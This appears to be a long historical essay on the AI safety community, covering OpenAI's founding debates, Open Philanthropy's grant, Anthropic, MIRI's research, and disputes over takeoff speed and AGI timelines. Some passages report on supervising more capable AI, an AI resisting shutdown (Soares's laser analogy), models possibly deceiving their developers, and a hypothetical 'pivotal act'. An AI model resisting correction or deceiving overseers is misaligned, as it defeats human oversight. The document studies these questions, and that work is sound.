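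On 2 January 2016 someone whose name is redacted in the court documents sent the essay to Musk, who forwarded it to his colleagues. Sutskever answered within the hour. He agreed that if takeoff was fast and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help the unscrupulous. He said OpenAI would therefore become less open as it came closer to AGI. The "open" in its name meant that everyone should share the benefits, he wrote, and it was "totally OK to not share the science", although sharing was useful for recruitment in the meantime. Musk replied, "Yup".

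Sutskever had answered the point about publication but not the one about racing. His answer was also hard to reconcile with what Altman had told the journalist Steven Levy weeks earlier, that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. Greg Brockman, another founder, was more careful when he told *Wired* in March that it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately.

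Others defended openness on its merits. Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, argued for public pressure against large secret projects. He also argued that if the first human-level AI needed very large computing resources, an amoral developer could download the plans and still lack the machine to run them. Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, favoured openness about safety methods and goals. But he warned that openness about source code and scientific results could tighten the competition just as advanced AI arrived, until no developer could take safety measures and still win. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, noted that AI safety researchers disagreed about openness, partly because many also feared the concentration of power.

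Events have supported Hibbard's point about hardware more than Alexander's image of a lone Dr Amoral. OpenAI concluded in 2017, according to its own timeline, that it would need billions of dollars' worth of computing. But that conclusion undermined its nonprofit structure, and so weakened one of the safeguards its founders had offered.

### The $30 million grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years. Open Philanthropy's director, Holden Karnofsky, who had criticised MIRI five years earlier, would join OpenAI's board and help to oversee its work on safety and governance.

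Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI to gain a close relationship with it, and did not claim that it particularly needed the money. OpenAI and DeepMind seemed to be the only two organisations that were trying to build transformative AI, were advancing the field and employed its best researchers. Such organisations would give safety researchers a place to work, make concern about AI respectable and influence policy if AGI came near. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to press for alignment research.

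Open Philanthropy also thought that its work on AI would matter most if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, and that OpenAI would then probably have far more influence than any group working only on safety. It found planning more than ten years ahead very hard, so it valued a relationship that would help it respond to events more than any single line of research. It had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI broadly, but after OpenAI's more recent statements it no longer knew of any clear disagreement.

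The announcement also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The people who judged OpenAI's leaders to be "highly value-aligned" were therefore close to them, though this does not show that their reasoning was wrong.

Ben Hoffman, a writer in the rationalist community, responded that spring with *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*. He argued that if OpenAI's research really led towards superintelligence, its existence made a race with DeepMind more likely. DeepMind had held a comfortable lead and could have stopped to check its work, but a credible rival took that freedom away. Each side would trust itself more than the other, see the other rushing, and rush in turn. Publishing results would also bring in more competitors, who might care less about safety.

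Hoffman thought OpenAI's research probably did not lead towards superintelligence, in which case, he argued, it drew money, attention and recruits from groups working on the real problem. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than its recent grants to MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley combined. Hoffman also said he had discussed OpenAI with many people who worried about AI, and none would defend its original conception as their own opinion.

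Readers who worked in machine learning replied that existing systems were nowhere near able to improve themselves, so talk of a race was premature. Another reader supported Hoffman's case with the "unilateralist's curse": if many people could take a risky step and only one does, that one has probably overestimated the benefits. In the discussion of Hoffman's follow-up, *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, readers also speculated about unstated reasons for the grant, such as a safety programme that OpenAI could not otherwise fund.

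Hoffman and Open Philanthropy were partly answering different questions, since he asked whether OpenAI should exist and Open Philanthropy asked what to do given that it did. Someone could think that founding OpenAI was a mistake and still think the board seat was worth having. But Hoffman's point about attention and prestige is an argument against the grant itself, because making OpenAI respectable to people worried about AI also made it easier for OpenAI to recruit them.

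### Anthropic

Dario Amodei, who had questioned Yudkowsky at MIRI's 2013 meeting, joined OpenAI in 2016 and led some of its safety work. *What just happened?*, a critical history by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, says that Amodei also drove the scaling up of GPT-2 and GPT-3, and that he justified this largely by arguing that alignment research needed a model strong enough to have a real conversation about human values. The researcher's understanding is that Christiano opposed this strategy inside the company.

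Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues, and they founded Anthropic in 2021. Tallinn led its first investment round, of $124 million, and Moskovitz took part. The founders said they would study how to make large AI systems reliable, interpretable and steerable. In 2023 the company argued that some dangers might appear only in the most capable models, so researchers had to have such models to study those dangers. It also argued that if powerful AI was coming regardless, it was better for developers focused on safety to be at the front.

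Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that he left OpenAI because he and his colleagues had their own vision of how to develop AI cautiously and honestly, and it was unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's. He said that OpenAI's commercial deal with Microsoft was not the reason. He also described a "race to the top", in which a company that behaves well puts pressure on its rivals to copy it. This changed the argument, because Anthropic would not have to reach AGI first, but only stay close enough to the front for others to care what it did.

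### How the premises have fared

Nobody can compare this history with one in which the three companies did not exist, and later progress is poor evidence that AGI was coming anyway, because they produced much of that progress. Work would surely have continued without them, since Google had money and talent, and its researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. The pace is less certain. According to *What just happened?*, hardly anyone at DeepMind except Legg sympathised in 2019 with the view that scaling up existing methods could bring AGI in about six years. OpenAI acted on that view, and DeepMind fell behind for a while. AGI could have been coming anyway, and OpenAI could still have brought it closer by years.

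Events have supported Anthropic's weaker version of the belief that an early builder has great influence. No company has pulled so far ahead that its choices settle everything. But in 2023 Anthropic published a responsible scaling policy, which committed it to add safeguards or hold back as its models reached stated levels of danger. OpenAI and DeepMind adopted comparable frameworks within about eight months. Anthropic deserves only part of the credit, because the idea came from outside evaluators, and governments were pressing for such commitments.

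The claim to be more careful has a mixed record. Anthropic trained an early version of Claude in 2022 but held it back until after ChatGPT appeared, partly to avoid speeding up the race. OpenAI's founders were soon struggling over who would control the company. In 2017 the other founders feared that Musk "could become a dictator", according to Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026). Brockman and Sutskever also questioned whether AGI was Altman's main motivation, according to Jacobs in *Musk vs. OpenAI trial begins with internal emails*.

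Musk left the board in 2018. Joshua Achiam, who was an intern at the time, later testified that Musk told the staff he was unhappy with OpenAI's progress against DeepMind and wanted to move faster (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Musk called Achiam a "jackass" for challenging him about safety at a company meeting. Amodei helped to present Achiam with a trophy of a donkey's backside, and the jury later saw a photograph of it (Mint, *The messy courtroom drama over AI's biggest breakup*). The judge accepted the jury's advisory verdict in May 2026 and dismissed Musk's claims (KTVU, *Live updates*), but the ruling did not settle who had been careful.

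OpenAI became less open, roughly as Sutskever had said it would, but safety was not the only reason. In October 2022 Altman emailed OpenAI's board in favour of releasing a small open model soon, before a competitor did. In the email, which the programmer Simon Willison has reproduced, Altman argued that this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded", although OpenAI had been founded to prevent a monopoly.

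The weakest premise is that joining in would not speed up AI development. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and *What just happened?* calls the launch one of the most accelerating events in the history of AI, because it drew many billions of dollars into the field. The following spring, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory to move faster. Hoffman was right to predict a race, though one might have happened without OpenAI. OpenAI's staff could say that someone else would have released a similar product, but *What just happened?* points out that the most likely company to do so also had researchers who said they were motivated by alignment and were telling themselves the same thing.

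The argument can also be reused. Altman and Musk distrusted Google and founded OpenAI. Amodei's group lost faith in OpenAI's leadership and founded Anthropic. Musk started another AI company, xAI, in 2023, and testified that his earlier view that the danger was too great had been "naïve". Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence. Each founder could reasonably believe he was more careful than the people he had left, and each new company added another competitor.

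### Did the warnings create the companies?

In February 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He credited Yudkowsky with interesting many people in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding when AGI was far outside mainstream opinion, and being "critical in the decision to start openai". Alton, in *The end is nigh*, states the link to DeepMind's first funder as fact, but gives the link to OpenAI only as Altman's opinion. Yudkowsky had spent months accusing Altman of endangering everyone, so it suited Altman to say that Yudkowsky had caused the thing he was criticising. Smoking Robot (2023), which reprinted the post, read it as a counter-attack.

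Independent evidence supports much of this account. DeepMind's founders were introduced to Thiel, and Legg had long been involved with the people around the Singularity Institute. Of OpenAI's founders, Musk recommended Bostrom's book in 2014. Altman recommended it in blog posts in early 2015 and thanked Amodei, Karnofsky and Muehlhauser, then still MIRI's director, for reading drafts. In April 2016 Musk wrote that AI was a double-edged sword whose power no single company or person should control, and added, "That is why we created OpenAI." Anthropic's founders and its first lead investor came from inside the community.

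The warnings reached the founders, and for OpenAI and Anthropic they were among the stated reasons for starting the company. Yudkowsky's personal influence on OpenAI's founding is harder to establish. In his 2015 emails to Musk, Altman gave Google as the reason to act and did not mention Yudkowsky, and both men had by then encountered the warnings through Bostrom. Legg and Hassabis also wanted to build AGI for its own sake, and would probably have looked for other investors if Thiel had refused.

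We can only guess whether the warnings sped up the development of AGI. Without them, DeepMind might have run out of money in 2011, or found an ordinary investor a year later. Sutskever might have stayed at Google and done similar work there. Some people who share Yudkowsky's fears think he is too hard on himself, because a trading firm, or a technology company whose leaders had never heard the arguments, might have built AGI instead. Yudkowsky thinks a few cooperating laboratories would have been much safer than several competing ones. The surviving emails can show why Altman and Musk acted in 2015, but not what Google would have done if they had not.

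## What did researchers think was worth studying if AGI came soon?

Researchers who feared AGI disagreed about what to study before it arrived. Most technical alignment work between 2014 and 2022 took one of two approaches. MIRI pursued agent foundations, mathematical research on what an ideal reasoning agent is. A growing number of researchers, many at OpenAI and DeepMind, pursued prosaic alignment, which assumes that AGI will come from scaled-up versions of existing machine-learning methods.

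Short timelines favoured the prosaic approach, because an AGI built within ten years would probably resemble existing systems, and researchers could learn about it by experimenting on those. But the lessons would carry over only if AI improved gradually. If AI went from harmless to overwhelmingly powerful in a single jump, researchers might learn little about the powerful systems from experiments on the harmless ones.

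### What MIRI studied

MIRI published its first research agenda in 2014. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* describes three challenges: designing an agent that reliably pursues a set of objectives, making it tolerate human error, and giving it the right objectives. MIRI concentrated on reliable agents because that challenge offered the most questions people could already work on.

In *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), Soares rated the progress of MIRI's public research on a scale from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable) and forecast the year ahead.

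| Area | Question | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalised induction | How should an agent form beliefs about facts it has not had time to work out, and about a world that contains the agent itself? | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Decision theory | How should it choose when others can predict or copy it? | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Vingean reflection | How can it trust a successor cleverer than itself? | 3 | 4 | 1 |
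| Error tolerance | How can its designers recover from their own mistakes? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Value specification | How can they tell it what people want? | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The work had gone best on abstract reasoning and worst in the two areas closest to controlling a real AI. MIRI had forecast a score of 3 for error tolerance in both 2015 and 2016.

### One result: logical induction

Ordinary probability theory deals with uncertainty about the world, such as how a hidden coin landed, but not uncertainty about things a reasoner could work out with enough time, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Its laws require that if one statement implies another, the second is at least as likely as the first. Every statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, implies every mathematical truth. So if that digit is a 7, a reasoner that follows these laws must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2 before doing any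 calculation, as Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues pointed out in *Logical Induction* (2016).

They proposed a remedy based on an imaginary market in which traders can buy a share in any mathematical statement. The share pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Its price is the reasoner's probability that the statement is true, so 50 cents means 50%. The traders are computer programs that have to work reasonably fast. On this account, a good reasoner sets prices so that no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, in *Stuff That's Happened*, called it a marketplace for "mathematical truth futures".

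Suppose a market charges 30 cents for a share that pays $1 if a statement like "this digit of pi is a 7" is true, for digits too far along to calculate. About one in ten of those statements will be true, so a trader who sells 1,000 shares collects $300, pays out about $100, and can keep doing this indefinitely. The rule forbids such a market, so the price has to settle near 10 cents. The same rule makes the reasoner learn subtler patterns. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) gives the example of a brilliant mathematician whose conjectures keep turning out to be true. The reasoner starts to give new ones high probabilities long before it can check them.

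The reasoner also learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones, without paradox. This mattered to MIRI because Löb's theorem had blocked its attempts to have an AI prove its successor trustworthy. According to MIRI, most of its progress on that problem came from replacing proofs with probabilities and related methods.

Nobody could use the method in a working AI, because it is very inefficient, its guarantees hold only in the long run, and it does not choose which questions are worth thinking about. Garrabrant and colleagues called it "ultimately impractical".

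Soares defended work such as logical induction in MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*. He valued logical induction because it gave a sensible way, in principle, to assign probabilities to mathematical claims, which nobody could write down a few years earlier. He called this kind of progress "deconfusion", and thought that ideas such as "aiming" an AI at a goal still needed it.

Soares also worried that people could reach AGI without any of this understanding, just as evolution had produced human intelligence without it. Evolution favoured genes that left more copies of themselves, but it produced humans who eat ice cream and use birth control. Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which adjusts a network step by step to reduce its errors. Soares feared that an AI trained this way might also end up with goals quite different from the ones its makers were selecting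 for. MIRI expected an AGI built on the principles of existing systems to be too opaque to align, even if researchers made those systems much more robust.

The comparison with evolution supports the worry that training can fail to produce the intended result. It gives less support to MIRI's remedy, a theory of ideal reasoning, because it does not show that such a theory would help. It also does not account for developers' ability, which evolution lacks, to inspect a system during training and adjust the process.

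### Starting from the systems that exist

In 2016 Dario Amodei, then at Google, was the lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which helped shape the other approach. His co-authors included Christiano and Steinhardt, who had questioned Yudkowsky at MIRI's 2013 meeting. The paper used the example of a cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase that was in its way, or cover up a mess so that it no longer saw one. It might also need more human feedback than anyone had time to give, experiment with a wet mop near an electrical socket, or fail in a building unlike the one where it had trained. Researchers could study versions of all these faults in existing systems. MIRI said the paper led it to cut back its outreach to the AI field at large and build closer ties with researchers at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind.

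Christiano had written agent-foundations papers, but in 2016 he asked researchers to consider "prosaic AGI", which developers would build without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. According to *What just happened?*, he was arguing against two groups. One thought nobody could do useful work before knowing what powerful AI would look like. Christiano replied that it might look like existing machine learning, in which case researchers already had something to work on. The other thought prosaic AGI would probably be impossible to align. He thought it was too early to give up, though he did not claim that anyone yet knew how to align it.

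The hardest problem was supervision. People can correct an AI's mistakes only if they can recognise them, and they will eventually be unable to judge the work of a system much more capable than themselves. Christiano's proposal, iterated amplification, was to use AI to help:

1. Train an AI to imitate the way a careful person answers simple questions.
2. Give that person many copies of the AI. The person splits a harder question into parts, hands them out and combines the answers.
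3. Train a new AI to give the whole team's answers by itself.
4. Replace the old copies with the new AI and repeat.

In iterated amplification, the AI learns at each stage only from a person working with assistants that people already trust. By 2018 there were two similar proposals. In Geoffrey Irving's "debate", two AIs argue against each other in front of a human judge, in the hope that lies are easier to expose than to defend. In Jan Leike's recursive reward modelling, AIs trained on easier tasks help people score performance on harder ones. Yudkowsky objected that iterated amplification hid the hard part of the problem in the interactions between copies of the AI, because each copy could be harmless while the team did something that nobody had checked.

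Such schemes also need time. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano argued that there would probably be enough, because people would build a slightly worse version before any very powerful AI. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling takes about 23 years at 3% annual growth, so even this "slow" takeoff would be extremely fast. AI would also transform the economy before anyone had a superintelligence.

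Slower progress would give people time to test AI supervisors, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose people can use a trusted AI to supervise one up to twice as capable, and testing each new supervisor takes a year. If AI's ability doubles every two years, they finish testing before the newest AI passes that limit. If it doubles every month, the newest AI is 4,096 times as capable as its supervisor by the time the tests end. Under Yudkowsky's fast takeoff, researchers would therefore have to get alignment right on the first system strong enough to be dangerous, with little help from its predecessors.

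### Dewey's doubts

Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published his reservations about agent foundations in 2017. Open Philanthropy had spent more than 100 hours trying to write a detailed case for the research, partly by talking with MIRI, before settling for a simple one. The simple case was that advanced AI will have huge effects, and people may be unable to intervene once it is capable enough. On this argument, designers who do not understand how an AI should reason will make many mistakes, and even a small one could be catastrophic.

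Dewey accepted much of this but doubted that the theory would apply to real AI. He had found no case in which a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a working system. Even the best-known description, a well-established model of a perfect learning agent called AIXI, had not done so. He thought the theory was especially unlikely to apply if advanced AI came soon, because such AI would look more like existing machine learning.

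Few AI researchers supported the work, either. The year before, seven computer science professors and a graduate student had reviewed five of MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy. Their reviews suggested the research had little potential to reduce the danger compared with other technical work. Dewey took this seriously but did not treat it as decisive, because he thought MIRI's work on decision theory was good philosophy even though few professional philosophers supported it.

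He was more hopeful about training AI to reason in ways that people approve of, an idea he took largely from Christiano. Christiano argued that an AI needs only a vague understanding of people to know that they would not approve of it killing them. A system that was roughly right would consult its users and avoid manipulating them, so it could improve from there.

Dewey thought a mature theory had about a 20% chance of significantly helping developers if there was little other alignment research. He lowered this to about 10% because other research might make the theory unnecessary. He still wanted some of the work to continue, because few others would pay for it and he respected the judgement of MIRI's staff. He thought MIRI was about the right size.

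Soares replied that he meant theories such as Claude Shannon's information theory and Bayesian probability, which help engineers choose the right tools. He also argued that some early design choices are very hard to undo. In the early 1970s the designers of the C programming language chose a way of marking where a piece of text ends, and it was still causing security holes decades later. Soares did not think every flaw in an AGI would kill everyone. He thought a careful team was more likely to fail to build AGI at all, or to notice that its system was misaligned but be unable to fix it in time.

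Another reader suggested that Christiano's approach might look better only because fewer people had tried to find fault with it. Dewey agreed that little work had gone into testing it. So the disagreement was as much about whether any other approach could work as about the merits of MIRI's mathematics.

### MIRI's secret programme

In 2016, MIRI planned to divide its time between agent foundations and a new machine learning agenda led by Jessica Taylor (MIRI 2016). The following year, its senior staff decided that AGI was more likely to arrive before 2035 than they had thought. One reason was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players without any great conceptual advance. They still thought there was a medium-to-high probability that AGI would not arrive by then.

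MIRI's leaders expected an early AGI to have more in common with existing machine learning than a later one would. That might have been a reason to study existing systems, but they thought systems of that kind were the most dangerous and put most of their effort into finding an alternative. They wanted new foundations for optimisation, meaning a general way of producing capable systems that would replace gradient descent and be easier to understand and align. They did not expect it to be faster or cheaper. Soares warned that programs built this way would not be classifying images any time soon.

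The programme grew out of ideas from Soares, Yudkowsky and their colleague Benya Fallenstein. Researchers wrote software to test their intuitions, mostly in the programming language Haskell. Agent foundations research had required an unusual sort of mathematician, but MIRI believed that good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute to this programme. MIRI's research team grew to about 20 by early 2020.

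In 2018 MIRI adopted a rule that most of its results would stay inside the organisation unless somebody specifically decided to release them. The most serious of MIRI's reasons was that a theory of how to build alignable systems might also help people build dangerous ones. Some discoveries don't carry this risk. Interval arithmetic, for example, tracks the rounding errors in a calculation without making it faster. But probability theory, which was developed for other purposes, underlies the neural networks that now classify photographs. MIRI could not tell in advance which kind of discovery it would make.

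The worry had also affected MIRI's researchers, who noticed that they shied away from ideas they might not be able to share. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. MIRI was in a hurry and expected outsiders to get little from half-finished ideas, so it did not want to spend time explaining them.

Short timelines weakened the case for secrecy. If existing methods were close to producing AGI, MIRI's ideas would come too late to speed anyone up. But its staff disagreed about timelines, and Soares did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI was near.

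MIRI expected the rule to make recruits harder to attract and assess, and to leave donors with less evidence to judge by. Outside researchers would be unable to build on the results or point out mistakes. MIRI hoped to offset some of the damage to recruitment but did not expect to reduce most of the other drawbacks.

In December 2020, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* quoted Soares as writing that the programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Progress was too slow, given how soon AGI might come and how hard they thought alignment was. MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million that year, including the cost of moving staff during the pandemic, compared with a planned budget of $2.1 million to $2.5 million for 2017.

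Soares did not know whether MIRI had done the work badly, the subject was too hard or the theory was wrong. Secrecy made it difficult for anyone else to find out. Outsiders could not try to rescue the project, learn from its mistakes or judge whether the secrecy rule had stopped anything dangerous from spreading.

The failure affected only part of MIRI's work. Its researchers continued to publish on agent foundations, and one of them, Evan Hubinger, wrote a comparison of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI using methods like those already in use. In 2021 and 2022, MIRI looked for more promising plans and supported agent foundations research on a smaller scale.

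### Pivotal acts and the 2021 dialogues

In late 2021 Yudkowsky, Ngo, Christiano and several others argued in online chats, and MIRI published the lightly edited transcripts. By then Yudkowsky thought the situation was "incredibly grim". According to MIRI, he thought the field had made almost no progress on alignment, and he had no promising research ideas of his own.

At the start of the first conversation, between Ngo and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky said he expected that, even if other problems went well, only a few groups would have AGI for the first three months to two years. After that, too many people would have code capable of destroying the world. One of the early groups would therefore have to perform a pivotal act, a single action with a powerful AI that would end the danger from other AI projects. His example was building tiny self-replicating machines to melt every GPU, the kind of chip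 on which developers train AI. He said he had no plan to do this. He meant it to illustrate how powerful the act would have to be and how politically unacceptable it would seem. He said he had another act in mind that would be easier to align, but he did not name it.

Ngo suggested that the pivotal act could be using AI to make progress on alignment faster than people could. Yudkowsky thought this would be more dangerous than using AI to design microscopic machines, because the AI would have to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail. He argued that an AI trustworthy enough for this work would already be aligned well enough to do something easier first. This directly challenged the prosaic approach, which relied on early AI systems to help align later ones.

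Ngo and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether an AI could be brilliant at science without being good at taking power. Ngo pointed to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could do some reasoning without seeming to pursue goals of its own. He argued that evolution had done little to shape human brains for science, so a machine with Einstein's ability at physics should be easier to build than one with the same ability at taking over the world. Yudkowsky thought that proving theorems and manipulating people drew on more of the same abilities than Ngo realised, and compared this to a system trained to drive red cars, which will also be able to drive blue ones.

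Yudkowsky and Ngo agreed on some points. Yudkowsky accepted that an AI might prove one very hard theorem by combining a vast number of shallow patterns, and that a system of modest general ability, trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world. In his written case, Ngo predicted that AIs would be superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many kinds of research while still far from fully general. Yudkowsky commented that he could easily imagine an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, before any catastrophe, but he doubted that an AI could safely design molecular machinery.

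Soares tried to explain why an AI strong enough for a pivotal act would resist correction. He compared its plan to a laser that must hit a small, distant target through fog and stray mirrors, refocusing and redirecting itself whenever something interferes. People trying to switch the AI off are one more kind of interference, and its designers would need it to overcome every obstacle except that one. The comparison fits best when an AI carries out a long plan in the open world. It applies less clearly to the bounded tasks Ngo hoped to use, in which people reward an AI for doing one limited job well.

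Christiano and Yudkowsky argued mainly about takeoff. Christiano thought developers essentially had the technology for AGI already and would scale it up over the coming decades, with gradual and predictable effects. Yudkowsky thought nobody yet knew how to build AGI, and that once somebody did, the AGI would quickly become powerful enough to save or destroy the world. Yudkowsky (2021) objected to Christiano's claim that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner. He wrote that the impact would come sooner relative to superintelligence, but that people who expected a slow takeoff usually expected the large effects to be further in the future.

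Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky could find evidence that the other accepted as decisive. In an exchange with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano said Yudkowsky was exaggerating how big a jump AlphaGo had been, and asked whether a graph of chess programs' strength over time would show a noticeable leap when neural networks arrived. In October, according to another transcript of their discussions, Yudkowsky counted one new result as an "iota of evidence" for Christiano. Two weeks later he wrote that EfficientZero, a program that reportedly learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames, refuted Christiano's view at the frontier of AI, if the report was true. In an exchange Soares published, Ngo asked whether GPT-3 supported Christiano's view, and Yudkowsky called it some evidence for Amodei's view, which he thought was close to Christiano's.

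Researchers also disagreed about how much governments would do about AI. Ngo expected them to put as much competent effort into AI as they had into fighting COVID. Yudkowsky expected almost none, and thought an effective ban would take something like the effort of a world war, with threats of force against former allies. Carl Shulman pointed out that the most advanced chips depended on one supply chain through the Dutch machine-maker ASML. Yudkowsky moved somewhat towards Shulman's view but doubted that the bottleneck would last.

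One obstacle was that Yudkowsky did not set out the theory behind his confidence. He said he had had little success explaining what different kinds of reasoning have in common, and he refused to list publicly what systems like GPT-3 lacked, because a correct list would help people build AGI. Ngo asked how they could make progress under those conditions. Ngo was being asked to give weight to a theory he could not inspect, much as donors had been with MIRI's secret research.

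### Where the two approaches stand

Empirical work now dominates the field. The companies train their models partly on human feedback, a technique that came out of the prosaic tradition, and MIRI has turned to campaigning. Ngo gives a critical account of this success in *What just happened?*. He thinks Christiano was right that AGI could come from existing methods and that a much slower takeoff was to be expected than Yudkowsky predicted. But he also reports that Christiano and others now take seriously the possibility of a rapid takeoff driven by software alone, so the gradual progress of recent years does not rule out a fast final stage.

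Ngo's main complaint is about supervision. Christiano, Irving and Leike justified early work on human feedback as a step towards better methods of checking AI, and Ngo says that those methods, by and large, never came. Anthropic instead handed more and more of the checking to AI models, and he doubts that the company can reliably tell whether its current models are deceiving it. He also objects to its push to automate alignment research, because a model that is good at such research will be good at capabilities research too. In 2021 he himself had hoped that AI would take over much of the alignment work. Supporters of automation argue that a model might be good at one kind of research without being as good at the other, in which case extra effort on safety would matter.

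A minority, including Ngo, is again arguing for agent foundations. He thinks that both MIRI and Christiano saw understanding intelligence mainly as a way to build an aligned AGI from scratch. He thinks it could also help theorists align an AGI that developers build from neural networks they do not understand. His description of MIRI fits its secret programme better than its stated aims. In 2018 MIRI hoped to pass its concepts on to whoever built AGI, and allowed that the easiest kind to align might also come from deep learning.

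Ngo urges researchers to panic less about short timelines and to choose questions that reward deep investigation, which would be bad advice if AGI arrived within a year or two. His argument supports doing theory even when AI systems are neural networks, but a convincing answer to Dewey would need an example of theory explaining or fixing a real system. AI that can prove hard theorems might speed up the mathematical part of the work, but it may help less with stating the alignment problem precisely, which Soares saw in 2018 as half the battle.

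## How did the community come to believe that AGI was near?

Researchers based their estimates of when AGI would arrive on trends in AI, comparisons with the human brain, and each other's opinions. Nobody had a reliable method.

Short timelines are as old as the community. Yudkowsky's plan of 2000 set a target date of 2010, and in 2011 Legg gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028. In *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, reviewed Yudkowsky's early forecasts, including predictions that nanotechnology would soon cause human extinction and that Yudkowsky's team could build AGI before 2010. Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky's arguments deserved serious attention but his confident numbers deserved no extra weight. The nanotechnology and AGI forecasts date from around 2000, when Yudkowsky was about 20, so they are weak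 evidence about his later judgement.

### The scare of 2017

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Some LessWrong readers had expected machines to master Go only shortly before AGI. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, later called what followed the "Great AI Timelines Scare of 2017". He remembers that a couple of leading AI safety researchers began to argue that AGI might be five years away. Many others, including close advisers to Open Philanthropy, expected it in 10 to 20 years.

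MacAskill wrote this in reply to Yudkowsky (2025), whose *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* accused Open Philanthropy and Oxford's effective altruists of expecting AGI far too late. Toby Ord answered Yudkowsky with forecasts from 2017, when he had asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute to draw curves showing how likely they thought AGI was by each year, without seeing each other's answers. The dates by which eight of them gave AGI a 50% chance were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The median was 2034, then 17 years away, and only one person expected AGI within ten years.

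Yudkowsky's own timelines seem to have been shorter. In 2017 he bet the economist Bryan Caplan at even odds that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030. MIRI's senior staff shortened their timelines that year. Others in the community disagreed, and *Thoughts on short timelines* argued that even a 10% chance of AGI within ten years was too high.

That October Yudkowsky published *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, the essay that did most to discourage people from waiting for a clear sign that AGI was near. It starts from a psychology experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in forms. Three-quarters of those who were alone reported it, but only a tenth did so when two actors beside them ignored it. Yudkowsky concluded that people hold back for fear of looking foolish, and that a fire alarm works because it makes leaving socially acceptable.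 He argued that no event would make it socially acceptable to act on the prospect of AGI. Experts can also be surprised by their own success. Two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur told Orville that human flight was 50 years away.

One reader wrote that he had been waiting for warning signs and would now stop waiting. The essay gives a good reason not to treat the lack of consensus as evidence that AGI is far away, but somebody could have made the same argument in 1970, and it gives no reason to think that AGI is close.

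The case for short timelines circulated mostly in private. While at OpenAI, Dario Amodei wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which he never released. In February 2026 he described it in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He had argued that clever new methods mattered little compared with a few basic ingredients: computing power, the amount and variety of data, the length of training, a goal that a system could keep improving at, and methods for keeping the calculations stable.

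The document's date is uncertain. Amodei placed it in 2017, but he also said that GPT-1, the first GPT model, had just come out, and OpenAI published GPT-1 in June 2018. *What just happened?* dates the document to around 2018. Amodei says that in 2019 he gave the idea about a 50% chance of being right. By 2026 he was 90% confident that within ten years AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center".

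### Two memories of the same years

In 2020, answering questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, Garfinkel remembered that a few years earlier many people in the movement had thought short timelines more likely than not and had expected AGI to emerge suddenly. Some had wondered whether to start a doctorate in machine learning, since AGI might arrive before they finished. He thought that the mood had since become calmer and that new evidence could not fully explain the change, though he warned that his memory might exaggerate it.

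Max Daniel, who moved in the same circles, replied that most of this did not match his experience. He and Garfinkel had both attended an AI strategy event in late 2017 or early 2018, and he did not recall short timelines being common there. The only remark he remembered about doctorates was a joke by Demis Hassabis, who dodged a question about timelines by saying there would be time to finish a doctorate. Few people he knew had changed their minds since 2017. He suspected that newcomers with machine learning backgrounds had changed the average view.

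Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, then corrected Daniel on two points. Shah had heard people say there might not be time for a doctorate, and thought this might be a difference between the San Francisco Bay Area and Europe. He also pointed out that he, Paul Christiano and Adam Gleave had not come from machine learning, but had moved into it because they disagreed with MIRI's approach. Daniel amended his comment.

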